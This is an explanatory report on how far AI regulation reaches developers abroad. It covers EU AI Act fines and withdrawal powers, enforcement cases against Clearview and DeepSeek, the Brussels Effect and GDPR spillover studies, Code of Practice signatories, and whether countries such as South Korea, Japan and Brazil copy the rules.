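The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A developer can offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding. Although the article calls these measures requests, a developer that does not comply can be fined.

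The student's injury would probably not lead to such a request, because the risk has to be systemic and at EU level. D's own authority would have to deal with the tutor under consumer or data protection law.

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined most of a year's revenue. The Commission must take proportionality into account, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same cap applies to refusing information or access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower cap for refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

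Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. The Commission then has five years to collect the fine, and each attempt to collect restarts those five years.

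The Commission can collect a fine fairly easily if the developer has money in the EU, because its decision is enforceable through the national courts of every member state. It could collect from a bank account in Dublin or, in some cases, from the money that European customers owe the developer. If the developer has no such assets, the decision has almost no practical force outside the EU.

### Clearview AI

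Clearview AI, the New York face-recognition company, had little business to lose in Europe because it sold mainly to American police forces. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million, and in 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not complied with its order. The British authority had already fined it about £7.5 million when the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

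Clearview challenged only the British fine. In October 2023 a tribunal accepted that the database involved monitoring people in the United Kingdom, but cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the scope of data protection law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, holding that selling to foreign governments does not exempt a private company from the law, and that a company can monitor people by automated means without anyone watching them. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

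The regulators had more success establishing jurisdiction over Clearview than enforcing their decisions. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, the company had not paid the fines imposed in continental Europe or changed its practices by October 2025. The Dutch authority had said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Noyb then filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which would matter mainly if the managers travelled to Europe.

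Claimants in Illinois, who had a court that could compel Clearview, obtained more from the company. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups had brought under the state's biometric privacy law, and agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database.

### Why courts rarely collect foreign fines

A New York court would almost certainly refuse to collect France's fine from Clearview if France asked. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Common-law courts apply the same rule to taxes. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords would not let India claim unpaid tax from a British company that was being wound up.

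Judges give two main reasons for refusing to collect a foreign government's fines. First, a fine is an exercise of a government's power over its subjects, so a court that collected one for a foreign government would be letting that government exercise its power in the court's country. Second, the court would have to either enforce every foreign penalty, including those meant to punish dissent, or judge other countries' policies. The Russian fines on Google show why requiring courts to enforce all foreign penalties would be a bad idea.

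The law treats compensation differently from fines because compensation goes to the injured person. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes taxes, fines and other penalties, and the Hague Judgments Convention covers only civil and commercial matters. If the student won €50,000 in D, he would have a better chance of collecting it in California than D's regulator would have of collecting a €50 million fine.

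States can agree to help each other collect money owed. EU countries collect many of each other's financial penalties under a 2005 framework decision, and tax authorities help each other under treaties. No treaty between the EU and the United States covers fines under the GDPR or the AI Act, and American threats to impose tariffs over EU fines on technology companies make one unlikely soon.

### Restriction, withdrawal and blocking

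A company that will not pay a fine may still care about losing a market. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, its spokesman reminded developers that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The July procedural rules let the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer might challenge this in court, because the AI Act authorised the Commission to set procedures for evaluations and fines, and it is debatable whether a power to ban a model temporarily counts as procedure.

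If the developer complies, it is technically easy to withdraw a closed model by refusing connections from the EU and telling cloud resellers to do the same. But the developer may not know that a customer in C sells an app in D. Withdrawal also harms local users, and Fortune (2026) reports that the EU sees its reliance on American software as a weakness.

If the developer refuses, the regulator has to turn to intermediaries. A 2017 regulation required EU countries to give their consumer authorities last-resort powers in cross-border cases, including the power to have websites restricted and domain names deleted. The free-expression limits on blocking apply to these orders too. Network operators can stop their customers from reaching an address, but users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Removing an app from a store stops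 most new downloads and updates.

D would have to block the tutor itself, because blocking the developer's website would not affect it. The student's phone connects to the firm's servers in C, which then send requests to the model in B, so a network operator in D sees no traffic to the developer.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them, with immediate effect, to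 stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

The order had only a partial effect. New users could no longer get the app from the Italian stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked in the first days. The order also did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, which an Italian company could download and run on its own machines without sending data to China.

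Another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator, made more progress with a narrower demand. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but within a year it was negotiating with the regulator about the wording of its notices.

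In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated almost at once. In February 2025 it appointed a domestic agent, admitted that it had not taken full account of Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads on the regulator's advice. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The app returned to Korean stores in late April with a revised privacy policy.

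The Italian and Korean data regulators had similar concerns about DeepSeek, and both had little power in Hangzhou, where the company is based. The Korean regulator offered DeepSeek a way back into the market, which the company seems to have wanted. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2023, when the Italian regulator gave it much the same order over ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the service in Italy, added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and reopened about four weeks later.

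### Open weights and the limits of withdrawal

Market pressure works on a company that can still control its model. If a developer has published the weights, it or a platform such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but neither can delete copies people have already downloaded. A recall of an open-weight model would therefore stop only some new downloads.

If the Commission withdrew a closed model because it was too good at attacking computer networks, people in the EU could still use open models with some of the same ability. In the British and American government tests mentioned earlier, the open model Kimi K3 managed a simulated attack on a company network, though much less often than the strongest closed models. Withdrawal could still help by giving software companies more time to fix flaws while open models caught up.

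For open-weight models, the Commission's most useful power is the power to keep a model off the market before release, if the courts uphold it. The Commission would need to know what the model can do while the developer still has the only copy, and the developer would have to be willing to obey. A Chinese developer with no European income could publish the weights on a server in China, and the EU could do little more than ask platforms not to host them.

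After a model's weights are released, regulators have to deal with whoever runs a copy. If the firm in C built the tutor on downloaded weights, D's authority could order the firm to add safeguards and, if it refused, ask the app stores to remove the tutor. Another firm could start selling a similar tutor built on the same weights the next day.

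## Whether companies apply one country's rules everywhere

A regulator with no power over a developer abroad may still change the model that people use in other countries. If building one product is cheaper than building several, the developer may follow the rules of its strictest large market everywhere, even where no law requires it. This is called de facto diffusion. In de jure diffusion, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

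For the student, the question is whether an EU law could make his tutor safer even if D is outside the EU and has no AI statute.

### Bradford's five conditions

In a 2012 article, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named companies' worldwide use of EU rules the Brussels Effect. She developed the idea in a 2020 book. The older name, the California Effect, comes from the common belief that carmakers met California's strict emission limits across the United States because building two versions of each car would have cost more. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* lists the five conditions that Bradford says the EU must meet to regulate the world this way.

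- The market is large, so companies want to stay in it.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
- The thing regulated cannot move away. A bank can shift its capital to another country, but a company that wants to sell to Europeans has to sell where they live.
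- The product is hard to divide, so the company gains little by making a separate version for each market.

The EU meets the second condition less well for AI than for chemicals or food, because the AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Whether the fifth condition holds depends on the rule. A company can easily vary a chatbot's opening notice by country, but not the data it trained the model on.

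Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the theory to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, and then whether to offer the EU version elsewhere. An EU market that is large in absolute terms gives the company a reason to stay, and one that is large relative to its other markets gives it a reason to sell the same version everywhere. They also considered customers outside the EU, who may leave if a product becomes more expensive or more limited, which would give the company a reason to keep a looser version for them.

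They thought the rules were most likely to spread for high-risk systems sold by large American companies, such as medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity to spread more easily than others, because a company would have to build them in early and would not want to maintain two versions of its software. They expected little spread for credit scoring and government systems, which companies often build for one country.

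The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so nobody can yet test the main part of this forecast. The duties on general-purpose models do apply, but they were not in the proposal that Siegmann and Anderljung studied. Siegmann and Anderljung did suggest that developers of such models might adopt some EU requirements everywhere, so that products built on the models would comply by default.

### Stay, split or leave

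The theory can be reduced to four amounts of money.

- P is the company's profit in the strict market, before the cost of the new rule.
- C is the cost of complying there.
- L is the loss from applying the strict rule in other markets too, through higher costs or customers who prefer the looser product.
- D is the cost of keeping two versions.

If the company stays in the strict market, it earns P − C − L there by selling one version everywhere, or P − C − D by selling two. If it leaves, it earns nothing there. It therefore stays if P is greater than C plus the smaller of L and D. If it stays, it sells one version everywhere when L is less than D.

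The table works through three rules with invented figures, in millions of euros a year.

| Rule | P | C | L | D | One version | Two versions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter on the model's answers | 400 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 320 | 375 | Stay, two versions |
| A rule on training | 400 | 50 | 30 | 250 | 320 | 100 | Stay, one version |
| A much stricter rule on training | 400 | 300 | 150 | 250 | −50 | −150 | Leave |

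The filter stays local because customers elsewhere would dislike it, and the company can easily switch it on based on a user's location. The rule on training spreads because a second version would mean training and running a second model.

In the last case, compliance costs 300 and the market is worth 400, but the developer leaves because applying the rule everywhere and limiting it to Europe are both too expensive. Companies whose products are hard to divide may therefore either apply a market's rules everywhere or leave that market. If the developer could serve a separate European model for 50 instead of 250, it would stay and earn 50, but the rule would not affect anyone outside the EU.

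Market size also limits what a small country can ask for. Suppose D is worth only 30 to the developer. The developer would still accept the filter, which costs 25 including the separate version, but it would leave rather than follow the milder rule on training, which would cost it 80. Only governments with very large markets, or the developer's home state, can expect a developer to change its training.

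For some rules, companies have almost no affordable way to separate the users a rule covers from everyone else. Under the American order of June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from Americans because it could not reliably tell them apart.

The decision rule leaves out two possibilities. A company can stay in the market and ignore the law, as Clearview AI did, if it expects nobody to collect the fine. L can also be negative, because customers in other countries may prefer the stricter product. The company then gains by selling it to them even if a second version would cost nothing. Frankenreiter treats this as a separate effect, because nobody outside the strict market is worse off. The company may not have offered the better product earlier because it had not yet paid for the design. Once the law has made it do so, selling the product elsewhere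 costs little. The law may also have made people notice a problem they had overlooked.

### What websites did after 2018

The best measurements come from data protection law, which covers a different technology from AI and involves different costs. The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare websites before and after that date.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted how many outside companies each site contacted when its page loaded, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic, because each contact can send data about the visitor to another company. They grouped the sites by where their owners and audiences were, and estimated how the number of contacts changed immediately after the GDPR began to apply.

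| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside companies contacted | Those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR did not require sites in the bottom row to change, but they did, by a bit less than a third as much as those in the top row. By October 2018 the bottom-row sites' use of cookies had returned to its old level, and by mid-November they were contacting more outside companies than before the GDPR.

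The study has no unaffected group of websites for comparison, and Peukert and colleagues decline to make strong causal claims. They concluded that the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook could not explain all of the drop. They also had to guess each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic. Some owners in the bottom row may have been responding to the law itself, because they had European visitors or feared that a regulator would think so.

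Frankenreiter studied what companies promised their users by collecting the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. American sites lengthened their policies by an average of 16.7% in the three months around the GDPR's start, and European sites by 59.6%. Much of the new text on American sites gave American users no benefit. He hand-coded 150 American sites for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as the right to have data erased. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 met more than half of the items for European customers, but only 10 did so for American customers.

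Airbnb's policy shows how easily a company can offer a legal right in some jurisdictions but not others. In April 2018 Airbnb told users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. By January 2019 its policy limited this right to "certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to extend the same protection to everyone, and that a site's share of European visitors made no significant difference. This suggests that sites didn't do so to avoid the cost of running two systems, since small sites can less easily afford that. Dating and adult sites were also unusually likely to protect everyone, probably because their users care about discretion. He suspects that large companies wanted to please customers or to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed. In either case, the companies expected to gain from treating everyone alike, and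 could later reverse the decision at little cost.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, found more support for the cost theory. In their hand-coded sample, 75% of companies used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites, a result the authors consider consistent with companies avoiding the expense of two standards. Their result may differ from Frankenreiter's partly because the studies measured different things. If a single policy contained a paragraph giving rights only to Europeans, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis would count it as the same policy, while Frankenreiter would count it as different treatment.

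Both studies of privacy policies examined companies' promises, which are easy to limit by country. Frankenreiter acknowledges that changes to a site's design, which Peukert and colleagues measured, are harder to limit. Together the studies suggest that a rule about users' rights usually stays local, while a rule that changes how a company builds its product can spread a little, though perhaps not for long. Training a model is far more expensive than building a website, so spillovers could be larger for AI, but the GDPR studies cannot show that.

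### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign.

The list has since changed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight names from an earlier version, none of them a well-known developer, no longer appear. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The list does not include Meta or the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek,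 Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the company's refusal to sign the Code in a post on 18 July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta said the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and use in Europe, and objected to possible delays in approval and to the disclosure of trade secrets (The Decoder, 2025).

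Signing the EU's Code of Practice shows that a developer has chosen to stay in the EU market. It does not show that the developer will apply the Code in other countries, such as Brazil or Kenya, because the Code is a way of complying with EU law. Meta's refusal to sign does not mean it has left the EU market. It has the same duties under the AI Act as other developers and must find another way to prove that it meets them.

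A company may behave differently when the request comes from its home government. In September 2026 Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary plan for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's objection was therefore not to safety commitments in general.

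### Safety frameworks

Most leading Western developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are the most promising place to look for diffusion, because the tests concern the model itself. If a developer finds that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and trains it to refuse, it will refuse those requests wherever it is deployed. Making a version without the refusals for users outside Europe would cost money and embarrass the company, so L is probably negative.

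The dates of companies' risk frameworks make it hard to credit the EU for them. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compares company frameworks with the EU's Code. It uses versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks from April and May 2025, before the Code was published on 10 July. Meta's dates from 14 July, four days before the company refused to sign the Code. Google's and xAI's are from after the Code's publication, but xAI had already published a draft in February. The comparison lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

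An obvious earlier cause is the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic already had one in 2023. When it announced that it would sign the Code, Anthropic said that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own policy. On that account, companies influenced the regulator, and the EU made compulsory what some developers were already doing.

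Laws may still affect whether companies keep following the frameworks, since a company cannot quietly drop a practice that a statute requires. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further than the law. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control (Anthropic). It applies to the company's frontier models, which people in many countries use, so a Californian law affects what users abroad receive. Bradford's theory is not needed to explain this, because California is regulating a developer based there.

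In late July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU Code (Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that the EU deadline prompted the explanation, but a company's own account of its compliance cannot establish whether the deadline also changed the work.

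### Products held back from Europe

Instead of applying EU rules everywhere, some companies offer a version with fewer features in the EU or delay releasing a product there. Several well-known cases date from 2023 and 2024.

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 and to about 180 countries in May, but not in the EU. The Irish data protection authority said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July, with more explanation of how Google used people's data and more control over it.
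- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and two other functions in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, which Apple said could weaken privacy and security. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. Press reports traced the problem to the GDPR and the use of Europeans' posts for training. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them.
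- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and added them at the end of February 2025.

None of these companies gave the AI Act as the main reason. The reasons given publicly came from data protection and competition law, and the Act's duties on models did not yet apply. Sora was also delayed in the United Kingdom, which has never been subject to the Act.

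Companies' stated reasons should also be treated with some caution, because blaming a law for a missing feature puts pressure on the people who wrote it. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would disadvantage rivals. A product may also arrive late because the company has not finished translating it or wants to start with fewer users.

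Most of the delays were short, which fits the decision rule if the cost of compliance was uncertain. Waiting a few months let a company learn what the regulator wanted, after which C fell below P. During the delay, the product was unavailable in Europe and unchanged elsewhere, so the strict rule protected nobody outside Europe.

When OpenAI returned to Italy in 2023, it introduced the age check for new users in Italy and the form that lets people in the EU object to training. Its American users got neither at that point. Meta did something similar in 2025, when it began training on Europeans' public posts and let them object, a right that most Americans did not have. Both companies were responding to rules that affect training, which the table above suggests would spread to other countries. But a developer can train one model for the whole world and still check where each piece of data came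 from, so a person's right to stay out of the model depends on where they live.

### What the comparisons cannot show

A developer's product looks the same in Paris and São Paulo if the developer applies an EU rule to everyone or if the rule changed nothing. Comparing regions can therefore show that a product differs between them, but it cannot distinguish a rule applied everywhere from one that had no effect.

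Comparing when companies changed their practices with when laws took effect helps, but the laws were not the only change. The EU's duties on models began in August 2025 and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Between those dates, developers released much stronger models, which would have needed better safeguards under any law. A better test would compare developers that sell in the EU with similar ones that do not, before and after the EU rules took effect, though there are few frontier developers of either kind. Chinese companies are the natural comparison, but they differ from American ones in home regulation, customers and use of open weights.

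Researchers can also see what companies publish more easily than what they do. Two companies can publish the same framework and follow it with very different care, just as a website can rewrite its privacy policy and keep collecting the same data. The Commission's evaluations of models could show whether a developer's testing covers all users or only European ones, if the Commission publishes enough of its findings.

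### Duties that travel and duties that stay

Subject to those limits, where a company must make changes to comply with a duty is a fair guide to how far that duty is likely to spread.

| Duty | Where the company makes the change | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for large-scale risks and reducing them | The model, mostly before release | Everyone who gets the same model |
| Protecting the weights against theft | The developer's own security | Everyone |
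| Publishing a summary of the training data | A public document | Anyone can read it, but only EU authorities can enforce it |
| Respecting objections to training | The training data | One model for all, but the developer can limit who may object |
| Marking AI-generated images and text | The step that produces the output | Either way |
| Age checks and complaint procedures | Accounts and screens | Mostly local |
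| Incident reports and a local representative | Paperwork | The EU only |

It is least clear whether companies will mark AI-generated content everywhere. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's separate code on labelling such content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies can extend marking to other countries or switch it off at little cost. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on everywhere, since removing them might look dishonest. But a company whose users want to pass off generated pictures as photographs would have a reason to remove them.

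How a regulator checks compliance can determine whether a developer changes a model in one country or everywhere. A developer can change a model's behaviour in one country with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them. If a regulator accepts the right wording in the prompt as compliance, the developer will probably keep the change local. If it tests the model's answers and finds that the prompt doesn't work, the developer may have to retrain the model, which would change it for users in every country.

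Suppose D is outside the EU, and an EU authority orders the firm in C to stop its tutor from giving teenagers dangerous dieting advice. The firm would probably filter the answers for everyone, provided that the filter worked in D's language. Based on the table of invented figures, we would expect it to filter them only for European users, because it costs little to limit a filter to one region. But parents in D would demand this filter, unlike one that customers there disliked, and the firm would have to explain why it protected children in Lyon and not in D. If the filter needed separate testing in D, the firm would have to pay for that testing, and no law would require it to.

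## Whether other countries copy the rules

If D is outside the EU, its parliament can still require the firm in C to do what it would otherwise do only by choice. Its drafters could adapt the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act or the advice of an international body. The question of de jure diffusion is how far governments do this with AI.

### Why governments copy laws

The simplest reason similar rules appear in other countries is that legislators copy them. Writing a technical statute is slow, and a ministry with few specialists saves time by adapting a text that others have already argued over. A well-known law is also easier to defend in parliament.

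Countries also copy rules to compete for investment, which often spreads lenient rules. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to allow most copying for data analysis, including AI training, and Singapore created a similar exception in 2021.

A country's access to a foreign market can also depend on its own laws. Under the GDPR, companies may send Europeans' personal data freely to any country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. Japan won that status in January 2019, after adding rules that gave data from the EU more protection than Japanese residents' own data had. CEPA, a think tank that maps the spread of the GDPR, says governments copied it partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep exchanging data with Europe. Albania, a candidate for EU membership, stated in its 2024 data protection law that it was aligning with the GDPR. Trade conditions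 can, however, discourage regulation. In November 2025 South Korea promised the United States that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

International bodies mostly spread principles. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and eight other states have signed its 2019 recommendation on AI, and that 193 countries have signed UNESCO's. Neither recommendation is binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind the states that ratify it, but none had done so by March 2026.

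Finally, a company that already follows a strict rule everywhere may want its competitors to face the same rule. Speaking in Brussels in 2018, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, praised the GDPR and called for a comprehensive privacy law in the United States. Congress has not passed one, so this kind of pressure does not always work. Companies that sell a different version in each market have little reason to push for such laws.

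### Telling copying from parallel invention

Two countries may write similar laws because they face similar problems. Researchers look for four kinds of evidence that one copied the other, and each can mislead.

- Shared wording is strong evidence if the phrase is unusual, but both texts may come from an older source. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in similar terms because both follow the OECD.
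- Timing can rule copying out, since nobody can copy a text that does not exist yet. But drafts circulate for years. Brazil's main AI bill dates from 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act but two years after the Commission proposed it.
- Citations show that drafters knew of another law, but few legal texts cite foreign ones.
- Interviews can reveal what drafters had in front of them, though the people involved may prefer to present their work as original.

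A law's numerical thresholds can be better evidence of what it copied than its wording. Much of South Korea's AI act resembles the EU's, but its threshold for safety duties differs from the EU's and matches the one in California's SB 53, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had also used. The threshold therefore probably came from the United States.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

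The August 2026 study *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose middle powers that are important as markets or rule-makers, with a range of regions and of languages their team could read. Because the sample is not random, its percentages cannot be generalized to all countries.

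Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Language models helped them find and classify the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. They also recorded the subjects on which a country had no provisions, and asked outside experts to verify the results.

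The 101 documents reviewed contained 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, were in binding law, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none of their own.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Whom they mainly bind |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | Developers of models, providers and deployers of systems |
| Brazil | 18 | Courts, election campaigns and offenders under criminal law |
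| United Kingdom | 12 | Online services and offenders under criminal law |
| South Korea | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
| Seven others | 21 | Mostly organisations in particular sectors |

Only the EU and South Korea legally require developers in every sector to assess risk. The study's abstract lists only the EU as legally requiring developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings also include Article 30 of the Korean act. In the sample, only the EU requires developers to report serious incidents.

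Governments that borrowed from the AI Act mostly took its category of high-risk uses. None adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name. Seventeen jurisdictions define some form of general-purpose AI. Fifteen of them only describe the technology or name what it produces, while the EU and South Korea also set a computing threshold. The most common defined term is "generative AI", which appears in 27 of the 52 definitions.

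As a result, most duties outside the EU and South Korea fall on the bank, school or government office that uses a model. This may be sensible for a country like D, which can enforce rules against those organisations but not against the developer. However, it means nobody in D is entitled to ask what the developer found before release.

The study cannot show how much of this is copying. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps to explain why the EU covers them best. They also recorded a link between two documents only when one names the other. Their interviews and expert reviews provide more evidence of influence. Two experts on Chile expected its AI bill to go no further in its present form, and one described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the AI Act. A reviewer of the Swiss findings said Switzerland's record is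 nearly empty because the country relies on the AI Act, which also applies to some companies outside the EU. A country may therefore decline to copy a foreign law because that law already applies to some of its companies.

### The data protection precedent

Data protection is the usual example of rules that have spread successfully from country to country. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and an average of 3.3 countries a year have followed, with the average rising to 5.4 since 2020. In a more recent count, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, Simpson lists data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions. Those 179 are home to about 80% of the world's people. The totals differ partly because Simpson counts jurisdictions, not only countries.

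Neither figure is a count of laws modelled on the GDPR. About 120 countries already had a data privacy law in early 2017, before the GDPR applied, and many of those laws followed a 1995 EU directive. The faster pace since 2020 is consistent with the GDPR encouraging imitation, but the spread of smartphones and online business would also have pushed governments to act. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds a strong GDPR influence in the first comprehensive laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. China's law shows that a government can borrow a law's structure without the political system around it, since Chinese security agencies keep wide access to data.

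Countries also continue copying after they pass a law. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries.

Only a few countries outside the EU have a general AI statute in force, and they have borrowed different things.

### South Korea and Japan

Like the AI Act, South Korea's act requires notices about generative AI, sets extra duties for the largest models and applies to companies abroad. It also singles out sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact".

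The Korean rule for large models is much narrower than the EU's. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk based on computing power alone. South Korea also has a computing power threshold, but its rule applies only if the model is among the most advanced and poses a severe enough risk. A developer can therefore face the EU's heaviest duties and none of the Korean safety duties for the same model. The Korean act has no list of banned practices, and much of it promotes the AI industry.

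It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's financial supervisor has partly filled this gap with voluntary guidelines, which ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident might grow into a risk to the whole financial system. The guidelines go further than the AI Act's duty to report by covering incidents that have not happened yet, but they carry no penalty and apply to only one industry.

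Japan has taken a different approach. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act sets government policy and asks companies to cooperate, but contains no fines. The mapping found no binding Japanese rule on general-purpose AI as of July 2026. Japan led the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process, which produced voluntary commitments for developers of advanced models, so it creates soft law in this field as well as borrowing it.

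Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses some of the same tools as European product law, including conformity assessment and testing. It requires checks before release and after a major update, but only for suppliers to the government. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a table of binding laws understates how much Japan regulates. However, a foreign developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government has less reason to obey than a domestic supplier.

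### Brazil

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved an AI bill, Bill 2338, on 10 December 2024. The bill is still before the Chamber of Deputies, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026). The Chamber's leadership had planned a vote for 27 May 2026. Political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar prevented it, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) by the law firm TozziniFreire. If the Chamber changes the text significantly, the Senate must vote again, according to *Brazil's AI Act* by the law firm Barbieri Advogados.

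The bill's structure is close to the EU's. It bans systems that pose "excessive" risk, puts duties on high-risk ones, requires an assessment before a system reaches the market, and sets penalties. Its copyright provision is original and would require developers of commercial AI to pay for the protected works they train on. *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*, in The Rio Times, describes this requirement as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. Technology companies warn that it would push training abroad. Most large models are already trained abroad, so their developers would pay little unless Brazilian courts applied the rule to copying outside the country.

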